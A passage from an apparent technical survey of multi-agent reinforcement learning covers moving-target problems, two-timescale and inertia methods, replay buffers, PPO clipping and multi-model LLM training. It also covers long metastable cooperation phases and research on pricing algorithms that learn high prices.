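Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much larger class of games, with any finite number of states and actions. Two players have exactly opposed interests, and every step has some chance of ending the game. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its rewards, but not the other's actions. Both players explore, and after each game they adjust their policies in the direction that their own experience suggests will earn more. The paper proved that if one player's learning rate is much smaller than the other's, the slow player's policies come close to equilibrium on average over the run.

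The proof needs unequal learning rates because with equal rates, the players can cycle at a constant distance from the equilibrium, even in one-state games. Averaging each player's policies over time solves this in one-state games, but that argument relies on convexity, which games with several states lack. With unequal rates, the fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player is in effect improving its worst-case result. Daskalakis and colleagues show that this worst-case problem has no bad local optima where the slow player could get stuck.

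The guarantee covers only the slow player, so the players have to repeat the training with their roles reversed to find a good policy for the fast one. The guarantee also applies to a policy picked at random from the run, not necessarily to the last one. The learning rates in the theorem are also tiny. Cutting the permitted error to a tenth means dividing the fast rate by a million and the slow rate by about 30 billion. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to find the best possible figures, so these are a poor guide to what would work in practice. Researchers also use the method outside proofs, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it among the baseline algorithms for a fighting-game benchmark.

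### Taking turns in cooperative tasks

When agents share a reward, they can also learn one at a time. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the advantage of this with three agents that estimate a hidden number. Each agent multiplies its noisy observation of the number by its own factor, and the goal is for the average of the three results to be accurate. At the example's noise level, an agent's best factor is 2 minus two-thirds of the sum of the other two agents' factors.

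If all three agents start at 0 and respond at the same time, they all move to 2, then to −0.67, then to 2.89, and the swings keep growing. If they take turns, the first moves to 2, the second to 0.67 and the third to 0.22. The first then moves to 1.41, and all three approach the correct value of 0.86.

Nekoei and colleagues prove that when agents share a reward and take turns learning, the reward always converges, because each best response either raises it or leaves it unchanged, and it has an upper limit. The agents may still settle on a mediocre arrangement that none of them can improve alone. The proof fails when agents have opposed interests. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players who took turns would keep switching between heads and tails forever.

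Learning in turns is slow because all but one of the agents are idle. Nekoei and colleagues therefore let one agent learn at a fast rate and the others at a slow one, and passed the fast role on after a set number of steps. They applied this to deep Q-learning and to PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, on 12 tasks with 2 to 10 agents, including collecting food, moving warehouse shelves and fighting battles in the video game StarCraft. They rescaled the returns in each task to run from 0 to 1:

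| Algorithm | Mean, one rate | Mean, two rates | Median, one rate | Median, two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0.363 | 0.404 | 0.464 | 0.507 |
| PPO | 0.534 | 0.599 | 0.578 | 0.714 |

On almost all tasks, the Q-learners with two rates also beat Q-learners that learned strictly in turn. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the two-rate method has three settings to adjust (two rates and the switching time) and the ordinary one has only one. When both had the same budget of 50 tuning trials, two-rate Q-learning still did better in 7 out of 10 tasks, a moderate advantage. Depending on the environment and algorithm, using two rates closed between 16% and 58% of the gap to methods that share all agents' observations and actions during training.

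### Who goes slowly?

Two agents that cannot communicate have no obvious way to agree on which one should learn slowly. If both choose the slow rate, their rates are equal again. They may also have no incentive to agree, since their learning rates can affect which one gets the better outcome.

Daskalakis and colleagues accept this limitation. Their players need a little coordination beforehand, and they leave open whether learners without agreed roles can have similar guarantees. One candidate is the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step and then updates its policy using the gradient there. It converged in their experiments with equal learning rates, but they could not prove that it always does. Another option is to put both timescales inside each agent, so the agents can be identical.

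Nekoei and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents have to agree on the rates and the switching schedule in advance. They consider this reasonable in many settings, and I agree when one designer builds all the agents. The agents' jobs may even guide the choice of rates. *Closing the Loop* (2025) used different rates for an agent that controls a shop's inventory and one that controls its product recommendations because their jobs differ. Over 20 runs, the study found learning more efficient and robust with different rates than with a shared fast or slow one.

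The objection is much stronger when the agents come from different designers. "Win or learn fast" partly answers it, because each agent sets its learning speed from its own results. In Matching Pennies, one player is winning whenever the other is losing, so they learn at different speeds without agreeing to, and they swap roles as they circle the equilibrium.

### Holding policies fixed

A different approach lets agents update their Q-values all the time but change their policies only occasionally. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide learning into long exploration phases. In each one:

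1. Every agent follows a fixed policy, apart from occasional random actions, and updates its Q-values.
2. At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if its Q-values show that the policy is within a small tolerance of the best.
3. Otherwise, it keeps the policy anyway with a set probability, called its inertia, and switches to a near-best policy the rest of the time.

During a phase each agent faces a stationary environment, so ordinary Q-learning theory applies. Batch learning also keeps policies fixed while agents collect evidence, but here an agent can replace its whole policy at once, so agents need inertia, which is some probability of keeping their current policy. The two perfect learners in the matching game swap actions forever because both always switch. If each instead keeps its action with probability 0.5, there is a 0.5 chance in each phase that exactly one of them switches,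 and they then match without having agreed on who should switch.

Arslan and Yüksel proved that in *weakly acyclic* games, the probability that the agents reach an equilibrium approaches 1 as the phases get longer. In these games, from any set of non-random policies, some sequence of improvements by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) describes them as games in which best replies cannot lead into inescapable oscillations. Weakly acyclic games include games with a shared reward, potential games such as the road games, and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Matching Pennies is not weakly acyclic because it has no equilibrium in non-random policies.

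The equilibrium may also be poor. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) notes that the algorithm does not guarantee the best result for a team. In the climbing game, the agents could settle on a reward of 7 when 11 was possible.

Although these agents need not agree on who moves, they must still agree on when each phase ends. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removed that requirement too. Without a common schedule, another agent may change its policy mid-phase. In the original algorithm the learning rate falls during each phase, so data from before the change keeps a large weight. If the rate is 1/k at the kth update and the other agent changes after 900 of 1,000 updates, 90% of the final estimate comes from before the change, compared with less than 1% at a constant rate of 0.05.

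Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore use constant learning rates, although a single learner in a stationary environment could not converge exactly with them. They also use inertia, which makes the other agents likely to keep their policies unchanged long enough for an agent's estimates to catch up. In a weakly acyclic game, suitable settings bring the probability that the agents play an equilibrium as close to 1 as desired. The agents do not have to coordinate their settings or timing, but they must all use this kind of algorithm.

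Yongacoglu and colleagues report that their approach extends to other games, with weaker guarantees. In general, the agents reach a set of policies that they never leave by playing best replies, but they may keep cycling within it. In Matching Pennies, this set contains all four combinations of heads and tails, so the guarantee excludes none of them.

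## Stored and reused experience in deep reinforcement learning

An agent that learns with a neural network usually trains on each experience more than once. Extra parameters set how long the agent stores each experience and how often it reuses it. Both matter for the moving-target problem because the other agents may have changed since the experience was collected.

### What a replay buffer contains

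A deep Q-network normally learns from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Each transition consists of a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. The network trains on random samples of these transitions, and once the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that replay steadies training and lets an agent learn more from each experience.

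If an agent learns alone in a stationary environment, its old experience is as valid as new experience, because an action in a given state has the same consequences whenever the agent takes it. But when other agents are also learning, stored experience may reflect policies they no longer use.

Suppose two agents play the coordination game, in which each earns 1 if they match. One of them has a buffer of 10,000 records and tries A and B equally often. Its partner played A with probability 0.9 during the oldest 8,000 records and with probability 0.2 since then:

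| Records | Average reward for A | Average reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest 8,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Newest 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Whole buffer | 0.76 | 0.24 |

B is now much the better action, but a network that fits the whole buffer will estimate a higher value for A. If the partner keeps its new policy, B's average in the buffer will overtake A's only when the buffer holds about 5,700 new records. With a buffer of 1,000, this would take about 570 new records. A Q-learner with no buffer and α = 0.01, starting with correct estimates for the old partner, would need about 170 steps.

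Jiang and Lu (2022) point out in *I2Q* that the records in a buffer reflect the average of the partners' policies over training. With an unlimited buffer, an agent would respond to its partner's whole history, much as in fictitious play. Learning only from the latest experience removes the lag from old records, but the target still moves as the partners learn.

Shortening the buffer is not always practical. Palmer and Bloembergen (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to fetch an item and carry it together to a drop-off point, with a reward only on delivery. Untrained agents often needed thousands of steps for one delivery, so each agent needed a large buffer, which held 250,000 steps. Trained agents needed about 37 steps, so the same buffer could hold about 6,800 deliveries. A buffer with a fixed number of steps therefore covers more past episodes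 as the agents improve.

### Weighting and dating old records

Before 2017, researchers who applied deep Q-learning to several agents often kept the replay buffer short or switched replay off. Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways to keep a long buffer.

In *importance weighting*, each stored record includes the probability that the other agents gave to the actions they took. When an agent later samples the record, it divides the probability of those actions under the others' current policies by the stored probability, then multiplies the record's effect on training by the result.

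In the example, an old record gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, if the partner played A, and 0.8/0.1, or 8, if the partner played B. With these weights, the old records alone give average rewards of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, which are correct for the partner's new policy. But a tenth of the old records carry four-fifths of the weight, so the estimates are noisy. Foerster and colleagues reduced the noise by capping weights at 2, which brings back some of the error. In the example, the cap would give both actions an average reward of 0.5.

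The other method adds a *fingerprint* to the network's input: the number of training iterations so far and the current exploration rate ε. The network can then learn that A earned 0.9 early in training and 0.2 later, instead of averaging the two. The fingerprint only has to indicate which stage of training a record came from; it doesn't have to describe the partners' policies. The method suits independent learners better than importance weighting, which requires the other agents' action probabilities.

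Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in small StarCraft battles of three marines against three and five against five. A separate agent controlled each marine on one side and saw only part of the map, while the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy. Training lasted 2,500 battles, and ε fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500.

Agents without replay did worst in every setting, so in these battles outdated records did less harm than having no replay at all. With networks that saw only the current observation, importance weights helped slightly and fingerprints helped greatly. Combining the two brought no further gain. The weights worked less well as ε fell, because most of them dropped to about ε or below, leaving few records with much influence.

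The gains were smaller with recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier in a battle, and neither method helped in the three-a-side battles. Foerster and colleagues explain that many random moves in a battle already indicate that it took place early in training. They could predict ε reasonably well from a recurrent network's internal state even without a fingerprint in its input.

### Ignoring misleading results

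In a cooperative task, a low reward often results from a partner's exploration or inexperience. An agent can therefore give less weight to bad results without working out how old they are. Hysteretic Q-learning does this by using a smaller learning rate for updates that lower a Q-value. Palmer and Bloembergen's lenient networks skip some of these updates.

A lenient agent skips a downward update with probability 1 − exp(−Kτ), where τ starts at 1 and shrinks as the agent repeats the same action in similar states. With K = 2, the agent skips 86% of downward updates at first and 18% once τ has fallen to 0.1. The agent stores this probability with each record, so it is still likely to skip the downward update from a bad early result, even if it samples that record much later.

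Too much leniency makes an agent overrate risky actions. Palmer and Bloembergen tested this by adding a second drop-off point to the carrying task. One point always gave a reward of 0.8, while the other gave 1 in 60% of deliveries and 0.4 in the rest, for an average of 0.76. Hysteretic networks learned to use the better point in 42.5% of 40 runs. Lenient networks did so in 75% of runs with ε-greedy exploration, and in all 40 when they also explored more in unfamiliar states and had the best settings. The last adjustment to those settings added about 1.7 million steps to the average run.

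*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps whole episodes out of the buffer. For each main choice an agent can make, the method tracks the range of total rewards that coordinated play brings and discards episodes whose total reward falls below that range. Each choice has its own buffer, whose size is set at 100 episodes so that it doesn't hold older episodes as the agents learn to finish faster.

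The test was a version of the climbing game in which two firefighters each pick up equipment and then meet at a fire. When the firefighters chose equipment out of each other's sight and all rewards were random, lenient networks struggled, while the new method mostly found the best combination. Adding randomly moving civilians made the new method's Q-values swing, and the agents coordinated poorly for long periods, though they could recover. The method works only if the programmer defines the main choices in advance and failed coordination gives a lower reward than the worst coordinated outcome.

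These methods all assume the agents share a goal. Against an opponent, a run of bad results may be the first sign that the opponent has adapted, and an agent that ignored those results would keep losing.

### Replacing the recorded next state

Jiang and Lu's I2Q corrects the content of each record. An ordinary Q-learner updates towards r + γ max Q(s′), where s′ is the next state in the record and depends on what the partners did. I2Q replaces s′ with the state that would have followed if the partners had responded optimally to the agent's action.

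To find that state, each agent learns a second set of values, for moving directly from one state to another. In a deterministic environment, these values don't depend on the partners' current policies, because a combination of actions that once led from s to s′ will do so again, however old the record is. The agent picks the state with the highest value among those that have followed its own action in s, and uses it in the update.

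In one of Jiang and Lu's test games, both agents get 8 if both choose the first of three actions, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. As in the climbing game, ordinary Q-learners avoid the best action, which earns −5.3 on average against a partner that chooses at random, compared with −4 for each of the others. I2Q assigns that action a value of 8, and its agents learned to choose it.

Jiang and Lu proved that I2Q finds the best joint policy if all agents share a reward, the environment is deterministic, and there is only one best joint policy. If there are several, adding the same tiny random rewards for every agent will usually break the tie. More exploration made I2Q learn faster but made ordinary independent Q-learners worse. I2Q also tolerates some randomness. In a task where three agents moved by up to 0.1 per step, it always escaped the inferior outcomes when random noise moved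 them by up to 0.03, but not when the noise reached 0.04 or 0.05.

*Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) extended the convergence guarantee to stochastic environments. According to the survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this guarantee requires the agent to sample every set of transition probabilities that its partners' policies could produce. Old records help meet this requirement because they come from many different policies.

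### Passes over a batch and the clipping range

In on-policy methods such as PPO, the agents collect a batch of experience with their current policies, train on it, and discard it. But PPO makes several passes over each batch, and after the first one the policies differ from those that produced the data.

PPO limits how far they can drift apart by *clipping*. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be the action's advantage, a measure of how much better it turned out than expected. For each action in the batch, PPO tries to increase

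min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)A)

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearer end of the range. Suppose a good action had probability 0.5. With a clipping range of c = 0.2, raising the probability above 0.6 brings no further gain in this formula. With c = 0.05, the gain stops at 0.525. (Papers call this parameter ε, but it has nothing to do with exploration.)

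When several agents learn, the clipping range also limits, though not strictly, how far each agent moves the others' targets in one update. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, found that ρ could exceed 1.2 with c = 0.1 and reach 1.6 with c = 0.3, and that its range widened with more passes.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) varied both parameters in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They tested on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of StarCraft II battles in which a team of 2 to 27 agents, each controlling one unit, fights the built-in AI. They used multi-agent PPO, in which each agent's policy uses only its own observations, but the value estimates used during training draw on information about the whole battle.

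Agents that made 5 or 10 passes over each batch performed well, but those that made 15 consistently learned worse policies. Splitting each batch into parts, with a separate update for each, also hurt performance. Undivided batches gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps, while agents that split them into four failed on every map tested. A clipping range of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high and steady final results, whereas ranges of at least 0.2 often led to worse ones. Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 passes on hard tasks, 15 on easy ones, and a clipping range below 0.2. Single-agent practice uses much higher values, with tens of passes and 32 or 64 parts per batch.

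Yu and colleagues hypothesize that fewer passes and tighter clipping help because they limit how much the agents' policies change. Part of the harm from more passes and looser clipping probably has another cause. *JointPPO* (2024) treats the whole team's policy as a single policy, so its agents do not treat one another as part of the environment. Its win rates on a hard SMAC map also rose with the number of passes until training collapsed, and a larger clipping range could make training unstable. The paper attributes this to overfitting to old data, which can also happen to a single agent.

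Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, studied clipping in independent PPO, where each agent's value estimates, like its policy, use only its own observations. Without any clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. A lower learning rate shrinks every update, while clipping mainly limits the large ones. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping may prevent catastrophic updates. The experiment had no comparison with fixed partners, so it doesn't show how much of clipping's benefit comes from steadier targets.

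### Clipping in larger teams

If each agent limits only its own change, the team's total change still grows with the number of agents. Sun and colleagues measured this total on SMAC with c = 0.1 and found that it rose almost in proportion to team size. They recommend ranges such as 0.03 to 0.08 for teams of 10 or 27, but warn that 0.01 can make updates too small for teams of five or eight to improve effectively.

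They support this advice with a theorem about the change in an agent's long-run reward after all N agents update. Let D be the total change in their policies and ξ the largest possible advantage. Apart from a common factor, the reward changes by at least the estimated gain minus a penalty of 2NγξD/(1 − γ). The estimated gain cannot exceed 2ξD, so at γ = 0.99 the penalty is at least 99N times as large as any possible gain. Sun and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee of steady improvement, but at such values of γ it only limits how much a small update can hurt and cannot guarantee that the update helps.

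Their experiments are better evidence. On four SMAC maps, agents with c = 0.1 consistently earned more than agents with c = 0.5 or 1. The agents with higher values soon stopped improving, especially in large teams. Clipping the probability ratio of the whole team's actions worked even better with 10 and 27 agents, but it requires information about every agent's policy.

### How independent PPO compares with centralised methods

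Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO matched or beat QMIX on several hard SMAC maps. QMIX, a widely used method, trains all agents together and uses a network to combine their Q-values into one value for the team. Independent PPO used a clipping range of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.0001 on most maps, and one to four passes over each batch.

Yu and colleagues later compared the methods with more tuning. The table gives median win rates in percent on four hard maps:

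| Map | Independent PPO | Multi-agent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor (6 units against 24) | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z (6 against 8) | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z (8 against 9) | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m (27 against 30) | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

Independent PPO's results on 6h_vs_8z varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Tuning also affected results. In the earlier comparison, independent PPO won 80% of battles on the corridor map and multi-agent PPO won none, but Yu and colleagues found no such gap.

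The agents in both studies shared network parameters, so they were not fully independent. Each agent learned from the whole team's experience, and all the policies changed together. The results show that agents can do without central value estimates on these tasks, but they are weaker evidence about agents that learn entirely on their own. Jiang and Lu, whose agents shared no parameters, concede that fully decentralised methods may still trail QMIX on hard SMAC maps.

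Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, questioned how much SMAC tests by training agents that saw only the time step and their own identity. On several maps these agents did as well as agents with full observations, because the battles were predictable enough to win by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. However, the restricted agents could not learn a good policy on four maps, including corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so this criticism does not explain independent PPO's strong results on those three maps.

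SMACv2, a new benchmark, randomises team composition and starting positions, and leading methods struggled on many of its scenarios. With these changes, agents that saw only the time step and their own identity could no longer learn successfully.

Yu and colleagues also compared independent and multi-agent PPO in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Central information mattered more as the number of players grew. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.0 points and multi-agent PPO averaged 23.9. With five players, the averages were 20.8 and 23.0.

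### Training several language models together

Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train teams of language models, in which one model may plan a task while others carry it out. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes training only the model that directs the others as the most common and least resource-intensive approach. The other models stay frozen, so the learning model has no moving target, but the frozen models cannot improve. Training all the models together with a shared baseline allows them all to improve, but the survey describes this approach as unstable without explicit normalisation.

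Such instability can also arise without moving targets. *Dr. MAS* (2026) traces it to GRPO, a method that samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one relative to the group's average and spread. If one agent's rewards differ systematically from the team's, its training signal becomes too large. Suppose 90% of all attempts succeed, but the team rarely calls on a helper model, and usually does so when an attempt is going badly. As a result, only 10% of the helper's attempts succeed. Scoring these attempts against the whole group makes the helper's average squared training signal about eight times what it would be if they were scored against each other. *Dr. MAS* solves this by normalising each agent's rewards separately.

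This problem would remain if the helper's partners stopped learning, so it is not an instance of the moving-target problem. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by training a model once with frozen partners and once with learning partners, using the same normalisation both times.

*TeamTR* (2026) does attribute instability to changing partners, and adds that updating the models one after another also creates a moving target. It draws on earlier theory to argue that teams of different agents are guaranteed to improve steadily only if their updates are sequential. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) offers a proof that the shared reward converges when a planning model and a second model, which turns its plans into actions, are trained one at a time. The proof uses the same reasoning as Nekoei and colleagues' for agents that take turns, and assumes that no round of training lowers the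 expected reward. Training on a limited set of examples cannot ensure this. Both papers' arguments are theoretical and do not measure how much simultaneous updates contribute to instability.

*JoMoHa* (2026) trains an "Engineer" model to write a harness, the guidance and structure for a task, and a "Solver" to work within it. A poorly matched harness can lower the Solver's success and may also distort the experience it learns from. The paper describes a possible feedback loop in which bad guidance and a declining Solver make each other worse, and reports that the Solver degraded when the two models trained alternately. Its remedies include updating the models on different schedules and normalising separately for each role, so they address both moving targets and badly scaled training signals.

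*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports that jointly training three interacting roles improved performance for more than 250 steps at a batch size of 128. At the same batch size, an earlier method, R-Zero, had reported improvement over 45 steps for its solver and 15 for the model that set its problems. *Multi-Agent Evolve* attributes its longer run to high-quality data and the interaction between the three roles. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much simultaneous updating contributed to R-Zero's instability.

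## Long temporary phases that look like cooperation

In one of Goll and colleagues' runs, two independent Q-learners cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma for about two million steps before cooperation collapsed. The run used γ = 0.8, T = 1 and α = 0.01, and the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and low Q-values. Within a few hundred steps, both were cooperating almost all the time. This phase was metastable, and the agents eventually fell into the oscillation that unequal updating causes. A researcher who stopped the run after a million steps would have wrongly concluded that they had learned to cooperate.

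### Why the cooperation lasts so long

Agent 1 starts with Q-values of 1.1 for cooperation and −1.1 for defection, and agent 2 with 0.4 and −0.4. At first, agent 2 earns an average of 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. But it cooperates 70% of the time, so in Goll and colleagues' model its Q-value for cooperation rises by 0.018 per step, compared with 0.016 for defection. As agent 2 cooperates more, it updates its Q-value for defection less often, so this small lead grows.

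Once both agents nearly always cooperate, each earns 3 per step, and their Q-values for cooperation approach 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Always defecting against such a partner would be worth 25, but the agents don't discover this because they hardly ever defect.

A rough calculation with the model gives the right timescale. Suppose an agent's estimate for defection is still 2.5 when its estimate for cooperation reaches 15. It then defects about once in 270,000 steps. Each defection gives a new value of 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but the update moves the estimate only a hundredth of the way there, an increase of about 0.15. The estimate takes about two million steps to catch up and stays below 3.5 for more than half of that time.

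More generally, such a phase lasts roughly

T exp(G/T)/(αH)

steps, where G is the gap between the two Q-values when the phase begins and H is the gap between the neglected estimate and its new evidence. Dividing α by ten makes the phase ten times longer. The temperature and the discount factor matter far more because they act through the exponent. The table shows how rarely an agent defects at T = 1 if its estimate for defection is still 0:

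| γ | Value of lasting mutual cooperation | Average wait between defections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 21 steps |
| 0.5 | 6 | about 400 steps |
| 0.8 | 15 | about 3.3 million steps |
| 0.9 | 30 | about 10 trillion steps |

At γ = 0.5, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would lengthen the wait from about 400 steps to about 160,000.

### Starting with high Q-values

Agents that start with Q-values around 25 skip this phase. With the same starting policies as before, agent 1 has Q-values of 26.1 for cooperation and 23.9 for defection. When it cooperates, it updates its estimate for cooperation toward an average of 2.1 + 0.8 × 26.1, or about 23, so that estimate falls and the gap between the two Q-values closes.

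An agent soon corrects an estimate of an action's value that is too high, because the high estimate makes it take the action. If the estimate is too low, the agent avoids the action and doesn't get the evidence that would correct it. High starting values therefore prevent this kind of phase.

Goll's thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective* (2026), reports the same phenomena in learners that remember the previous round and learn values for joint actions, so long temporary phases are not confined to independent learners without memory.

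### Pricing algorithms that charge too much

The same question matters economically when firms let learning algorithms set their prices. If the algorithms settle on high prices without any agreement between the firms, customers pay more, but competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated two Q-learning sellers of similar products.

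Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, which gave it 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers explored ε-greedily, choosing a random price in period t with probability ε = exp(−βt). Calvano and colleagues tested 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 values of β up to 0.00002. A session ended when each seller's preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

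Average profits ended 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on α and β. Calvano and colleagues argue that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. After one seller cut its price, the other temporarily charged low prices too, and both then gradually returned to high ones.

Two further results support this interpretation. At α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, both sellers were playing a best response to each other in about half the sessions, and on average a seller could have gained only 0.2% by changing its strategy. High profits also mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. With γ = 0.35, sellers gained only 16% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, and sellers without memory also gained little. (Up to 12 points of such gains can arise simply because the exact competitive price is not among the 15 options.)

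### The case for incomplete learning

In 2023, however, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin concluded from their own simulations that seemingly collusive prices result from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports. On this view, even the apparent punishments may be by-products of learning.

In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the strategies may have stopped changing because the sellers had almost stopped testing alternatives. At α = 0.125 and β = 0.00001, sessions took 850,000 periods on average, and by then ε had fallen to about 0.0002. The schedule implies that each seller explored only about 35 times during the last 100,000 periods of an average-length session and would explore only about 20 more times if the session continued forever.

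The sellers also explored at the same time. Both followed the same schedule, so when one explored, its rival's exploration rate averaged 50%. Much of what a seller learned about rarely used prices was therefore learned against a rival that was choosing at random. Lambin later argued that simultaneous exploration is central to high prices among sellers without memory, and found more competition when sellers entered the market one after another.

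Market simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also support this. Prices in them depended on whether sellers learned about prices they had not charged as well as those they had. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) adds that high prices in Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's work broke down when exploration favoured low prices.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described a mechanism for such phases in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each keep 2 dollars or pay them into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money, but ε-greedy Q-learners with α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 cooperated most of the time when g was high.

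While both players cooperate, occasional defections earn more, so the estimated value of defection rises until one player switches and the other soon follows. Both then earn little, and their estimates for defection fall quickly because they defect all the time. Their rarely updated estimates for cooperation still reflect the period when both cooperated, so they return to cooperating. These simulations started with Q-values above the highest possible long-run reward, which shows that high starting values do not always prevent misleading cooperation.

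Banchio and Mantegazza proved that cooperation of this kind is impossible for players with identical starting values if ε is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g). This threshold is about 0.18 for g = 1.2 and 0.67 for g = 1.8, so at g = 1.8 the players would have to choose at random two-thirds of the time to be sure of escaping. The same mechanism can sustain high prices in Asker and colleagues' market.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The later journal version argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to the same algorithm. At one price change an hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. A seller with γ = 0.95 weights a profit 200 periods away at only about 1/30,000 of an immediate one, so it has little reason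 to wait for collusion.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that learning is slow and leave the timescale as an open issue. They also accept that some high prices are mistakes. They think the short-sighted sellers without memory in earlier simulations probably kept prices high because they failed to learn. The mechanism that Banchio and Mantegazza describe also concerns learners without memory, so it doesn't explain why the strategies of Calvano and colleagues' sellers were so close to best responses.

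### Newer evidence on how long high prices last

In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024, revised August 2026), Xu and Zhao proved that high prices among ε-greedy sellers without memory are temporary. Their result covers a class of two-player games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and simple price competition. As ε approaches 0, the long-run probability of the competitive equilibrium approaches 1. A chain of single exploratory moves leads to that equilibrium from every other resting point, but leaving it takes at least two exploratory moves at once.

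The wait can still be very long, because exploration can also undo progress. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two sellers share a high price that earns each of them 0.5 per period, so its Q-value is 5. One seller then explores a very low price that earns 0.1. The update moves that price's Q-value toward 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, although charging it permanently would be worth only 1. If a price cut later disrupts the high price, the sellers may try this overrated low price, earn less than its Q-value implied, and both return to higher prices. Each round lowers the inflated estimates, but further exploration of unprofitable prices raises them again.

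In Xu and Zhao's simulations with 100 prices, the time to reach the competitive equilibrium grew explosively with γ. Stopping just one seller from exploring unprofitable prices made that time manageable. The learning rate α had no consistent effect. At γ = 0.75, lowering α first lengthened the time to equilibrium, then sharply shortened it, then lengthened it again.

Xu and Zhao's theorem is consistent with the lasting cycles found by Banchio and Mantegazza, who let the size of each update shrink to zero. This removes the random fluctuations that eventually end the high prices in Xu and Zhao's model. The theorem also does not cover Boltzmann exploration, under which sellers rarely test prices with low Q-values. Arthur Dolgopolov showed in 2024 that Boltzmann learners without memory can keep cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma as exploration vanishes, but only if they learn fast enough.

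Memory can change the outcome even when learners never stop exploring. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied learners that remember one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and explore at a constant rate. (Meylahn also co-wrote *Artificial Collusion*.) These learners never settle on one strategy for good, so the study measured the share of time they spent on each. It tested 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each one ten times for 200 million periods.

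For some combinations, the learners spent most of their time cooperating, usually through Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. To predict when this would happen, Meylahn and Schäfer looked at how easily random fluctuations could reverse the order of two Q-values. They compared the smallest gap between Q-values under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift with the smallest gap under constant defection. Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation and P the reward for mutual defection, on a scale where defecting alone earns 1 and cooperating alone earns 0. Cooperation should then dominate if

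γ > 2(1 + P − R)/((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(1 + R − P)])

With P = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.85 for R = 0.7 and 0.54 for R = 0.8. The rule is a heuristic, but it matched the simulations well. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where perfect predictions score 1 and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

| Study | Game | Memory | Exploration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
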